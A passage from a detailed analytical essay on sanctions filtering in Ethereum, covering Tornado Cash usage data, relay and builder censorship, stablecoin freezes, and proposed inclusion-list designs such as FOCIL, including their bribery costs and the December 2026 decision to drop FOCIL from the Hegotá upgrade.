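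The difference can be large. Filtering relays made only 16.4 per cent of that day's deliveries, but at least 43 per cent of MEV-Boost blocks had passed through a sanctions filter, because Regulated delivered 2,776 of them. Many of those blocks probably also reached the proposer through neutral relays, and most would probably have contained no payments involving sanctioned addresses even without a filter. Neither percentage measures how many payments a relay refused.

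The newer figures also leave out blocks that validators build for themselves, whereas the 2022 and 2023 figures were shares of all Ethereum's blocks. MEV Watch acknowledges that leaving these blocks out may overstate filtering across the network, because they tend to be neutral. For all these reasons, 16.4 per cent in 2026 can't be compared directly with 79 per cent in 2022 or 27 per cent in 2023. Filtering relays clearly hold a much weaker position than at the peak, but it's unclear from these figures whether less filtering happens now than in 2023.

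The largest remaining unknown is whether builders filter. In the later reading, one builder, Titan, made 53.3 per cent of MEV-Boost blocks and the next two made another 31 per cent, but MEV Watch does not record whether any of the three filters. If Titan alone began to leave out a class of payments, more than half of MEV-Boost blocks would exclude those payments, and the published share for filtering relays might not change.

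## Whether the Ethereum filters stopped the sanctioned activity

The sanctions on Tornado Cash could have scared users away, kept their payments out of Ethereum's blocks, or cut off the stolen money the Treasury was pursuing. Relays and builders decided only which payments entered a block, so a fall in Tornado Cash's use isn't in itself evidence that their filters worked.

### How long a filtered payment waits

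Ethereum picks a proposer at random every 12 seconds. If a share *c* of blocks leaves out listed payments, a listed payment has a 1 − *c* chance of entering any given block. Its average wait is therefore 1/(1 − *c*) blocks, or 12/(1 − *c*) seconds.

With no filtering, the formula gives a wait of 12 seconds. With filtering at its November 2022 peak of 79 per cent, the wait is about 57 seconds. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports a similar estimate that Buterin gave on a developers' call in August 2022. If 80 per cent of validators filtered, he estimated, a listed payment would get in after about five blocks, or a minute.

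| Share of blocks that filter | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | almost none |
| 79% | 57 seconds | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 7% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 98% |

The wait for a listed payment doubles each time the unfiltered share of blocks halves. Filtering half of all blocks adds only 12 seconds, while raising the filtered share from 98 to 99 per cent adds ten minutes. Even at 99 per cent, about 95 per cent of listed payments would get through within an hour.

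The formula assumes that the payment offers a high enough fee, that unfiltered blocks have room for it, and that validators who filter their own blocks still accept everyone else's. In the scenario Koppelmann feared, which never happened, a majority would reject any block containing a listed payment. The network would then discard the block, its proposer would lose the income from it, and other proposers would have a reason to leave such payments out. With 51 per cent of validators filtering, a listed payment would wait about 24 seconds on average if they accepted other validators' blocks, but would never go through if they rejected blocks containing such payments.

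*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) proves that no proof-of-stake network can guarantee that a payment will be included if a majority of validators refuse to vote for it. Earlier work had shown that an attacking majority can stop a network from processing honest users' transactions. The paper argues that the same limit applies to validators who refuse to vote for certain payments, because the network's rules cannot distinguish them from attackers.

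### The delay in practice

Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the delay by running a computer in Europe that recorded 316.5 million transactions as they arrived on the network between April and November 2022. They compared each arrival time with the timestamp of the block that included the transaction. They then compared the delays for Tornado Cash transactions with those for other transactions in the same blocks that offered fees within 10 per cent of theirs.

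In November 2022, Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 29.3 seconds, up 85 per cent from 15.8 seconds in August. Comparable transactions waited an average of 8.7 seconds in November. Measurements from a second computer in the United States also showed longer waits for Tornado Cash transactions in February and March 2023, although that comparison did not adjust for fees.

These measurements fit the formula well. If 63 per cent of blocks are filtered, which was MEV Watch's figure for late October, the formula predicts an extra wait of about 20 seconds. The measured waits are a little shorter than the formula's because most people send a payment partway through a 12-second interval.

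Wahrstätter and colleagues also attribute at least 46 per cent of the 443,831 blocks made between 15 September and 15 November 2022 to companies that filtered. Flashbots' relay alone delivered that share. The figure is lower than the peak on MEV Watch because it averages over two months in which filtering was still spreading.

A twenty-second delay makes little difference to someone using Tornado Cash, because its programs set no deadline for a deposit or withdrawal. It can matter on an exchange, where the price may move or the trade may fail while the transaction waits. A filter that delayed AI agents' payments could likewise spoil a trade, but it would do little to hinder an agent renting a server for a phishing site.

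### Users left before the relays began filtering

Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 16,347 deposits and withdrawals through Tornado Cash in July 2022 and 1,630 in October. Most of that drop came in August, before relays began supplying Ethereum's blocks on 15 September.

One large filter operated between the sanctions and the switch to proof of stake, when companies called miners still competed to make the blocks. Ethermine had about 22 per cent of the network's mining power, and the number of its blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by almost 90 per cent after the sanctions, from about 203 a day to 21. Other large miners' numbers fell by 50 to 65 per cent. Ethermine's larger fall suggests that it was filtering, while the fall at the other miners shows that users were sending fewer payments. The other miners' figures probably understate the loss of users, because those miners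 could include payments that Ethermine refused. A filter on 22 per cent of blocks would have added only a few seconds to the average wait, far too little to explain the drop in use.

BNB Smart Chain and Polygon provide a better test, because Tornado Cash also ran on them and they did not use Ethereum's relays. Cristodaro and colleagues found that weekly Tornado Cash transactions fell by more than 90 per cent on all three chains within a month of the sanctions. The relay filter cannot have caused this fall, because BNB Smart Chain and Polygon had no such filter and Ethereum's began only after transactions had fallen.

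The three chains are not fully independent. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that many users moved money through Ethereum before using Tornado Cash on another chain, and that major wallets applied the same compliance software on every chain. They also had no similar unsanctioned service to compare with Tornado Cash. These problems make it harder to tell why users left, but they don't make the relays a more likely cause.

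Users had several other reasons to leave in August. Tornado Cash's main website went offline, its public code repository disappeared for a time, some exchanges began to block its addresses, and wallets disabled access or displayed warnings. Each departure also made the service less private for everyone who stayed. If 1,000 people have each put one ether into a pool, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, while a pool with only ten depositors offers little privacy.

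The effect of sanctions on a mixer depends a lot on whether a company runs it. Customers of Blender.io, a Bitcoin mixer, deposited 351 bitcoin in the month before OFAC listed it in May 2022. Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions afterwards, and think the likely cause was the removal of its website. Tornado Cash's programs kept running without a website, so people with enough technical knowledge could still use them. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counts 487 addresses that deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, between 9 August and 1 October. Only 75 of them had deposited before the sanctions, though some of the others may have belonged to earlier users with new addresses.

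### Whether Tornado Cash recovered

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compares Tornado Cash's activity on Ethereum before the sanctions with its activity afterwards, up to December 2023. Average weekly transactions fell by about 72 per cent, with deposits falling from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. New depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week to 70.

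Other estimates of the fall in use range from 68 to 97 per cent, because some are based on the number of transactions and others on the amount of money, and they cover different periods. Brownworth and colleagues found that use stayed low for the rest of the period they studied.

Brownworth and colleagues also found that most of the pools recovered after an initial rush of withdrawals, as people again put in more than they took out. The pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held less. They conclude that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool.

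That recovery was smaller than it sounds. The three smaller pools together gained about 2,400 ether on average, but the largest lost about 4,300. The average before the sanctions also starts in January 2020, when the service was a few months old and its pools were still filling.

Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data run to June 2025, report a much worse outcome for Tornado Cash. They write that its Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking even after the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list.

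Their own totals don't support so steep a fall. Every deposit and withdrawal in a pool is the same size, so the pool's balance is that size multiplied by the number of deposits minus the number of withdrawals. This means the four pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025, only about a quarter less than 200,000. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, also found that deposits continued to exceed withdrawals. The New York researchers' account of the balances therefore looks more reliable, although both teams agree that far fewer people used the service.

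The New York data end too early to show what happened after the delisting in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no visible rebound in weekly use of Tornado Cash over the following three months. They attribute this to lasting fear and a smaller pool of users, but some former users may also have stayed away because a less risky service was available. Wu and Bear report that by 2025 Railgun, a rival that rejects deposits linked to known hacks, handled about 70 per cent of transactions across Ethereum's main privacy services. The pending trial of one of Tornado Cash's developers may also have deterred users.

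### Builders and the August 2023 ruling

Use of Tornado Cash had fallen, but Ethereum still settled the payments that users sent. Brownworth and colleagues studied 12 large builders that made about 79 per cent of blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023. The rise partly reflects demand, since builders can't include payments that nobody sends, but it shows that filtering did not keep the service off Ethereum.

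On 17 August 2023, the Texas district court upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, the builders of 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, although several large builders had regularly included them before. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the ruling, which removed doubt about whether OFAC could sanction a program.

In the same month as the ruling, American prosecutors unsealed charges against two of Tornado Cash's founders and arrested one of them, and OFAC put the other on its sanctions list. Builders may have reacted to the arrest as much as to the judge's reasoning. Either way, they responded to a legal threat when it became more definite, a year after the sanctions began.

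Almost all the remaining payments then went through one company, Titan, which built 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks between February and December 2023. Among builders other than Titan and a smaller one, Faith, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions fell from a little over 1 per cent by about 0.8 percentage points after the ruling. Across all builders, it fell by only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

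One willing builder was enough because, by this formula, the average wait is still under two minutes when 89 per cent of blocks are filtered. But if Titan had also changed its policy, users would have depended on much smaller builders and on validators who made their own blocks. Brownworth and colleagues call this resistance to censorship fragile. A high volume of settled payments can hide that they all depend on the same firm.

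Proposers behaved more consistently than builders. The two largest, which together proposed about 40 per cent of blocks, regularly accepted Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. None changed its policy during the study. Proposers could avoid these transactions without seeing a block's contents by choosing relays and builders with known policies.

Money does not seem to explain why some proposers accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Those blocks carried 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees, the tips that users add for faster inclusion. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the proposers had philosophical reasons. Two of these researchers suggest in Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) that large companies that value an open network help to keep it open.

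The fee data are weak evidence that proposers accepted Tornado Cash payments on principle. A proposer who connects to every relay and takes the highest offer will sometimes accept one without having any view about it. Priority fees are also only part of a block's value, and the builder's direct payment to the proposer may be more important. Indifference would explain the proposers' behaviour equally well, and an indifferent company is more likely than a principled one to start filtering if a regulator asks.

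### What happened to the stolen money

The Treasury wanted to stop hackers from laundering money, so a fall in total use is a success only if hackers account for much of the fall. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* compares deposits from February to July 2022 with those from the same months of 2023. The total fell by about 85 per cent, from $2.8 billion to $425 million, and the amount TRM links to crime fell by about 77 per cent. The company, which sells blockchain investigation services, adds that North Korean hackers largely moved to other mixers.

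Criminals put much less money through the service after the sanctions, but the sanctions deterred lawful users even more, so crime's share of the remaining money grew. TRM describes that share as nearly doubling, although its own percentages imply an increase of about half.

Some of the drop in criminal money may have had nothing to do with sanctions, because a few very large thefts dominate the totals. Chainalysis, another tracing company, found that the Harmony bridge hack alone supplied 65.7 per cent of the stolen money that entered Tornado Cash in the 60 days before the sanctions, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Any period without a theft that large would show a drop, even if the sanctions had no effect.

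Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors who had received their funds from a centralised exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities, fell from about 14 per cent before the sanctions to under 3 per cent afterwards. The share with money from unidentified addresses rose from 76 to 95 per cent. These figures fit TRM's finding that cautious users were the most likely to leave, though an unidentified address does not necessarily belong to a criminal. Wu and Bear also cite a 2025 study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of Ethereum-related security incidents up to the middle of that year.

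Sanctions had mixed results on Bitcoin too. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) finds that sanctions were effective against at least half of the Bitcoin users and services on OFAC's list, while the rest kept sending and receiving money through their listed addresses. Those listed for cybercrime or drug offences were among the most persistent, because they were already breaking other laws and had less to lose from breaking sanctions law.

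### Freezing stablecoins

When a stablecoin's issuer freezes an address, the token's program rejects every transfer from it, whichever validator proposes the block, so payments are blocked rather than just delayed. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined freezes of the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. After cases that did not fit the study of evasion were removed, 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses remained. The issuers had frozen more than $1.5 billion at these addresses, about $1.4 billion of it in USDT.

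Many freezes came too late. When the freeze took effect, at least 7.3 per cent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 per cent of the USDC addresses were already empty, and another 12.6 and 5.7 per cent, respectively, held less than $1,000. All of these addresses had received stablecoins earlier. Some owners may have anticipated a freeze, while others may simply have spent the money.

Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which a substantial sum left an address within about four minutes before a freeze, totaling $25.7 million. Far more, about $1.55 billion in USDT, left between roughly one day and three months before a freeze. That is slightly more than the issuers froze in total, though it probably includes ordinary payments by people who didn't know a freeze was coming. Faster freezing would therefore stop some large transfers, but an issuer would have to identify most targets days or weeks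 earlier to make a big difference.

The same study reports that over 94 per cent of freezes had no matching public OFAC listing. Its counts suggest that the figure is nearer 98 per cent, since only 41 of the 2,113 addresses appear on OFAC's list. It would be easy to conclude that issuers mostly freeze people without legal grounds, but several innocent explanations are possible:

- Court records mention another 139 of the addresses, so a judge or prosecutor may have been involved.
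- A further 461 showed a pattern typical of phishing, in which a fraudster sends transfers of zero value so that a lookalike address appears in the victim's payment history.
- Some court orders are sealed, and public records can lag behind a freeze.
- Foreign governments have their own sanctions and courts, which the study mostly did not cover.

That leaves about 1,470 addresses, or 70 per cent, with no public explanation. Issuers may have had a good reason for every freeze, such as a police request or a customer's report of theft, but outsiders can't check. The study also can't show how often issuers make mistakes, because it leaves out freezes they later lifted.

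### Which measures worked

The relay filter contributed very little to the decline in Tornado Cash's use. Most users had left before the filtering began, and those who stayed waited about 20 seconds longer. The threat of prosecution and the loss of websites, wallets and exchanges explain the decline much better.

The effects of the legal threat and the loss of services are hard to separate, because companies withdrew services largely out of fear of the law. Both worked best on people who had something to lose. Garantex, an exchange that OFAC had also sanctioned, operated where the legal threat was weak. Chainalysis pointed out that Russia did not enforce American sanctions, so customers outside US jurisdiction had "virtually no incentive to stop using Garantex".

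Stablecoin freezes were the only technical measure that reliably stopped money from moving, because one company controlled every transfer of its token. A relay or builder could keep a payment out of only the blocks it handled itself, so the payment still went through if one large competitor accepted it.

Prison does not deter an AI agent, so a legal threat can work only through its owner or the companies that serve it. A delay of 20 seconds or two minutes would also do little to deter the agent, because it can wait.

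## Inclusion lists: making a network unable to filter

In late 2023, Tornado Cash payments still got into Ethereum's blocks within minutes because one large builder, Titan, kept accepting them, though no rule required it to. An inclusion list would add such a rule, under which the network accepts a block only if it contains the pending transactions on the list. In the most developed design, fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), a random committee of validators writes the lists. Ethereum has not adopted FOCIL, and Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 developers agreed to remove it from Hegotá, the upgrade that was meant to introduce it.

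### Why supporters wanted a rule

The share of blocks from filtering relays fell in 2023 without any change to Ethereum's rules, but competition may not be enough protection. In *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the researchers Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song acknowledge that dominant builders and relays now censor very few transactions. They still want a rule because this "can change suddenly and unpredictably", and because they think a valid payment's inclusion should not depend on anyone's preferences.

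The events of August 2023 support them, because most builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions within two weeks of the Texas ruling. Neutral relays couldn't make up for that, because a relay can only pass on the blocks that builders send it.

Thiery and Song also expect the builder market to stay concentrated. Some users send their transactions privately to a favoured builder, which can then make more profitable blocks than its rivals and attract more private transactions. A validator who dislikes the big builders' policies can assemble its own blocks, but it earns less. With inclusion lists, it could keep using builders' blocks and still influence what they contain.

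### A list written by one proposer

Researchers first tried having a single validator write the inclusion list. *Spec'ing out Forward Inclusion-List w/ Dedicated Gas Limits* describes a design in which the proposer of one block also publishes a list of transactions for the next block. According to *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)*, developers considered a version of this design, EIP-7547, for an earlier upgrade but rejected it after objections to the mechanism.

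An inclusion list with one author protects a payment only if that author is willing to list it. Suppose someone bids in an auction on Ethereum and a rival wants to keep the bid out until the auction closes. The bidder pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and a tip, which goes to whoever assembles the block. The rival only has to offer a bribe slightly larger than the tip, however valuable the item is. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) estimate that in late 2025 about €0.10 was enough to keep a typical transaction out of one block, and most of that was the cost of paying the bribe through a smart contract.

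A list from a single proposer raises the price of censoring a transaction to about €0.11. The proposer loses no income by leaving a particular transaction off its list. Coercion works too, because a government that can pressure one large staking company controls every list that company's validators write.

### One payment, slot by slot

FOCIL gives the job to 16 validators at a time. Its current specification, *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024), builds on Glamsterdam, an upgrade tentatively planned for 26 January 2027. Glamsterdam splits each block into a beacon block, which the proposer publishes, and a payload of transactions, which the builder publishes a few seconds later.

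Suppose a user broadcasts a payment from a sanctioned address and all the large builders refuse such payments. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and FOCIL would work as follows:

1. During the first nine seconds of a slot, each of 16 randomly chosen validators looks at its own copy of the mempool, writes a list of pending transactions and broadcasts it. One of them includes the payment.
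2. At nine seconds the deadline passes. Validators still forward lists that arrive later, but they won't hold the builder to them. The builder has the last three seconds to collect any list it has missed and finish its block.
3. When the next slot begins, the proposer chooses among the builders' offers. Each offer states which members' lists the builder has seen, and the proposer should accept only one that covers every valid list it has seen itself.
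4. Between three and six seconds into that slot, the builder publishes the payload. Attesters, the validators who check the block, look for any listed transaction that is missing without an excuse.
5. At the start of the following slot, validators decide what to build on. If the builder left the payment out without an excuse, they keep the beacon block but discard the payload. The slot then contains no transactions at all, and the builder collects no fees from it.

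An older abstract by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues had a stricter rule, under which attesters voted only for blocks that included the listed transactions. The newer version discards the transactions but keeps the proposer's part of the block.

Each list can hold at most 8 KiB, enough for about 70 simple transfers, so the 16 lists together add no more than 128 KiB per slot. Members may choose transactions at random, by fee, by waiting time, or in some other way.

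When a listed transaction is missing from a block, an attester's software checks whether the transaction could have been added at the end, given the state of the network after the last transaction in the payload. The builder is excused if the sender no longer has enough money for the fee or the block has no room left. Builders therefore don't have to drop a profitable transaction to make space for a listed one, but the guarantee is weakest when the network is busiest.

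A committee member might send one list to half the network and a different one to the other half, so that validators disagree about what the builder had to include. FOCIL therefore lets each computer pass on up to two lists per member, which is enough to expose the conflict. Anyone who sees two different valid lists from the same member for the same slot ignores both but still counts the other 15 members' lists.

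The specification exempts two kinds of transaction. One carries blobs, the bulk data that other networks store on Ethereum. The other is the frame transaction, a planned format for accounts that set their own rules for approving payments. According to Ethereum's official page *Hegotá*, such an account could have a spending limit, require several approvals or let someone else pay its fees. An owner might well want these features in an AI agent's account, but under the current draft, FOCIL would not protect payments made in that format.

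### The chance that nobody lists a payment

If a share *c* of validators leave sanctioned payments off their lists, the chance that all 16 members of a committee omit them is *c*¹⁶. At 79 per cent, the peak of relay filtering in November 2022, this is 0.79¹⁶, or about 2.3 per cent. At 90 per cent it is about 18.5 per cent. If no one lists a payment, a new committee can list it in the next slot, so the average wait is 12/(1 − *c*¹⁶) seconds.

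| Share that filters | Chance that no member lists the payment | Average wait with FOCIL | Average wait without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 79% | 2.3% | 12 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 90% | 18.5% | 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 85% | 1 minute 21 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 13 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

FOCIL would have made little difference to the delays Tornado Cash's users experienced, which were already short. It would help most if filtering became nearly universal. With 99 per cent filtering, FOCIL would cut the average wait by more than nine-tenths.

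These figures depend on several assumptions. The 79 per cent was a share of blocks, and the share of validators who would filter their own lists could be much smaller. Validators earn income from using MEV-Boost but not from making a list, so they would have to decide to filter it. The share could also rise suddenly, since a few exchanges and staking pools run many of the validators.

The formula also holds only if every neutral member sees the payment in time and has room to list it. A developer in the discussion thread for *EIP-7805* warned that this may not be true. If most validators' software lists the transactions with the highest tips, all 16 members will produce nearly the same list, and a payment with a low tip will appear on none of them. If 79 per cent of validators filter and each of the others has only a one-in-four chance of listing the payment, the chance that nobody lists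 it rises from 2.3 per cent to 42 per cent. Listing the transactions that have waited longest would help, because a payment that builders keep refusing gradually moves to the front of the queue.

Most importantly, FOCIL requires validators who filter their own lists to enforce everyone else's. The limit that Wahrstätter and colleagues proved still applies to FOCIL. It can overcome filtering by nearly all builders and most list writers, but not if a majority of attesters reject blocks with sanctioned payments.

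### Who would carry the legal risk

DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* reports criticism that FOCIL would create new risks for validators. *Ethereum's 2026 "Hegota" Upgrade Aims to Hardwire Censorship Resistance with FOCIL* (Oramas, 2026) names Tornado Cash as an example of the sanctioned entities critics had in mind. Tornado Cash was no longer on the sanctions list by then, but hackers' addresses still are, so the concern still applies.

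The risk differs with the validator's job. A committee member faces little risk because it can leave any payment off its own list. A builder faces more, because its whole payload would be rejected if it omitted a listed payment. Today a proposer can avoid sanctioned payments by connecting only to filtering relays, but under FOCIL it would have to accept an offer that covers all the lists. Attesters now accept a block whether or not it contains a sanctioned payment, whereas FOCIL would require them to reject a payload if a listed sanctioned payment was missing.

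Supporters can reply that an attester applies the same mechanical test to every transaction and does not choose whom to help. That distinction may not matter under sanctions law. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash doesn't settle the question, because the judges did not consider whether a validator who helps enforce the inclusion of a hacker's payment is dealing with the hacker.

A reply in the *EIP-7805* thread suggests anonymous lists, which would hide which member listed each transaction, though its author thinks the idea needs more research. Anonymity would protect the committee members, who are already free to leave a payment out, but builders and attesters would still have to accept any listed payment.

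Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2026) worry in *Price of Censorship* that proposers may stop proposing or move abroad if their country's law requires them to leave out certain payments and FOCIL takes away their reward when they do. Ethereum's validators would then be concentrated in fewer countries, where a smaller number of governments could pressure them. Nobody knows how many would leave. Validators could comply with sanctions in 2022 at almost no cost, so their behaviour then is weak evidence of what they would do if complying reduced their income.

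### Bribing a committee

Committee members earn nothing for listing a transaction. Thiery and colleagues considered paying them but decided that a fee system would add more complexity than it was worth. Their design relies on altruism instead, since one honest member out of 16 is enough to get a transaction listed.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein think this makes the committee cheap to bribe. Any payment above zero would persuade a member who cares only about money, so the main expense is delivering 16 separate bribes. They put the total at no more than €1.54 per block for a typical transaction. Someone could keep a payment out for an hour, or 300 blocks, for at most €462, which would be well worth paying if the delay made a rival's large loan go into default.

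Their calculation assumes that every validator will take a bribe. If only 90 per cent will, the earlier formula gives a fully corrupt committee in 18.5 per cent of slots. A two-minute blockade needs ten such slots in a row, and the chance of that is about one in 20 million. Even if 99 per cent take bribes, the blockade succeeds only about a fifth of the time. A long delay therefore requires almost every validator to run software that accepts bribes. Spiesberger and Hartenstein point out that over 90 per cent of validators adopted MEV-Boost despite warnings about censorship, but MEV-Boost more than doubled some validators' income, and these bribes would be worth very little to each committee member.

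A more realistic danger is that validators hand the writing of lists to specialists, as they did with block building. Spiesberger and Hartenstein consider this plausible because members could sell space on their lists to people with private transactions. If one company wrote most lists, 16 members would give little more protection than one.

A builder can also get around an honest committee. Thiery and Song note that it could leave the slot empty and lose the reward, or fill the block with its own worthless transactions so that nothing else fits. Filling blocks soon becomes expensive because the base fee rises by up to 12.5 per cent after each full block. The fee more than triples after ten full blocks, and after 50, which take ten minutes, it is about 360 times as high. Both methods can delay a transaction briefly but can't keep it out permanently.

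### Rival designs

AUCIL, an auction-based alternative, pays committee members from transaction tips for listing transactions. It assigns certain transactions to each of its 32 members so that each does best by listing its own share, as long as the others do the same. Members then combine one another's lists and bid to have their combined version chosen. Including more lists strengthens a bid, so leaving one out makes a member less likely to win.

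Saraf and colleagues describe bribing everyone who has listed a transaction under AUCIL as "prohibitively expensive", but Spiesberger and Hartenstein put the cost at no more than €3.30 per block. Their figure is for a transaction with a typical tip of around €0.01. AUCIL puts transactions with higher tips on more lists, so it may protect them much better.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein propose FairFIL, which lets a builder leave any transaction out of its block but requires it to publish a list of the omitted transactions that would have fitted if it had taken the highest tips first. About 30,000 validators, acting as a committee, compare this list with their own copies of the mempool. If a majority finds a transaction missing from both the block and the list, the committee rejects the block and the builder loses the full reward. The next builder must include everything on the list or lose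 its own reward.

| Design | Who decides what a block must include | Cost of blocking for 1 block | Cost for 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inclusion list | nobody | about €0.10 | about €1 |
| List from one proposer | 1 proposer | about €0.11 | about €1.10 |
| FOCIL | 16 validators | up to €1.54 | up to €15.40 |
| AUCIL | 32 validators | up to €3.30 | up to €33 |
| FairFIL | a fixed rule that about 30,000 validators check | about €0.10 | about €141 to €402 |

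These are Spiesberger and Hartenstein's estimates for a typical transaction in late 2025. A long blockade costs about ten times as much under FairFIL as under the older designs, but FairFIL gives no protection in the first block, when a bid in a closing auction may need it most. It also depends on validators having nearly identical mempools, and Spiesberger and Hartenstein's first measurements suggest that they do.

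They also replayed 214,600 real blocks from September 2025 to see what FairFIL would have caught. On average, builders had left out 8.3 transactions per block that would have fitted under the tip rule. This count includes every such omission, even where a builder preferred a more profitable private transaction, and doesn't show how many were related to sanctions. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Thiery and Song's statement that little censorship now occurs, which uses a different definition. Most of the omissions were short delays, as 87.4 per cent of the omitted transactions could still have gone into the next block.

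FairFIL would make the legal problem more awkward, because a builder that refused a sanctioned payment would have to publish it on a list that forces the next builder to include it.

Saraf and colleagues study a different approach, in which several proposers each fill part of the same block, so anyone who wants to keep a payment out must bribe all of them. They measure resistance to censorship as the attacker's expected cost divided by the fee the user expects to pay. With fees at early 2026 levels, this ratio is about 0.09 with one proposer and about 2.5 with 49.

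Several proposers may include the same transaction, which wastes space. Saraf and colleagues found that the best of three payment rules gives a proposer the tip only if no other proposer includes the transaction. This gives proposers a reason to pick different transactions. In the model, wasted space soon levels off as the number of proposers grows, while censorship resistance keeps rising. The model assumes that proposers don't collude and that the attacker pays each proposer that leaves the transaction out, even if another includes it. An attacker who paid only if the censorship succeeded would generally spend less.

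A ratio of 2.5 also amounts to little money when fees are low. If a user pays €0.10 in fees, the attacker spends about €0.25. Spiesberger and Hartenstein find that bribing 16 simultaneous proposers costs only a few cents more than bribing FOCIL's committee. The advantage of this approach is legal flexibility, because a proposer in a country with strict sanctions could leave out a payment without losing its other income, and a proposer elsewhere could include it and earn the tip.

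Bribery matters most for auctions, loans and trades, where a rival may profit from a short delay. Companies apply sanctions filters because they fear prosecution, so making bribery more expensive won't stop them. The best protection against these filters is a large number of independent people who can each get a payment listed, which FOCIL provides more directly than the other designs do.

### Dropped from Hegotá

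FOCIL had been moving steadily towards adoption. In January, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) reported that developers had moved FOCIL out of the Glamsterdam upgrade, despite strong support for it, to keep the upgrade small. *Checkpoint 9* (2026) reported that by April they had chosen it as one of the headline features of the Hegotá upgrade. Thiery and Song described it as technically mature, with prototypes in 8 of the 11 main programs that validators run.

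The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* set 31 August 2026 as the target date for a first test network. One planned test would run a deliberately censoring builder to see whether listed transactions still got through, but nobody had yet written dedicated tools for that test. In September the Foundation ranked 62 proposals for the Hegotá upgrade and rated FOCIL one of two "must-ship" items, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). In late November, Ethereum's official page still listed FOCIL as the main feature of an upgrade expected in the second quarter of 2027.

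Less than two weeks later, Thiery and Song themselves led the move to withdraw it. According to Basis Desk's summary of a report by the news site Unchained, all six teams who write Ethereum's transaction-processing software agreed. A developer at one of them, Nethermind, objected to FOCIL's complexity, and a contributor to another, Erigon, thought the current design was not ready. In September, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) had noted, as a lesson from Glamsterdam, that a proposal's champions often underestimate complexity.

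The developers also want Hegotá to concentrate on frame transactions, a more urgent change that would let accounts adopt signatures that a quantum computer can't forge. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, added that advanced AI models may have found ways for ordinary computers to attack the cryptography behind today's signatures, though no AI company has confirmed this. The decision still needs formal approval at a meeting in the week of 7 December. FOCIL could return in a later upgrade, but it has no date.

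Until then, builders' policies will still determine how quickly a sanctioned payment gets into a block. The decision also shows how hard such a guarantee is to introduce. Ethereum's developers value neutrality more than almost any bank or cloud company does, and they had broad support and years of research to draw on, but they still gave priority to a more pressing security problem.

### What guaranteed inclusion would not change

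FOCIL would bind only the people who make and check blocks. Wallets could still refuse to send a payment, trading websites could still turn users away, and exchanges could still refuse to convert the proceeds into dollars. Refusals like these probably drove away far more of Tornado Cash's users than the relay filter did.

A stablecoin issuer would also keep its power to freeze funds. Suppose a thief tries to move USDC from a frozen address and a committee member lists the transaction. Attesters would check the signature, the fee and the available space, but not whether the transfer will succeed, so the builder would have to include the transaction. The token's program would then reject the transfer, and the thief would lose the fee without moving the money.

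People who want to stop harmful agents would lose little if inclusion were guaranteed, since the relay filter caused only short delays. But guaranteed inclusion would also prevent a government from using a much stronger filter, in which nearly every builder refuses a payment for hours. Supporters of neutral infrastructure want to rule out such a filter, while people who expect dangerous agents to hold their own cryptocurrency may want to keep the option.

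FOCIL also protects only transactions that users make public. A trader who sends an order privately to a builder, to stop competitors from copying it, gets no help from the committee.

### Whether an API, a cloud or a card network could have one

FOCIL depends on a public rule about which transactions are valid, on operators who can replace one another, and on omissions that outsiders can detect. Most other shared services lack all three.

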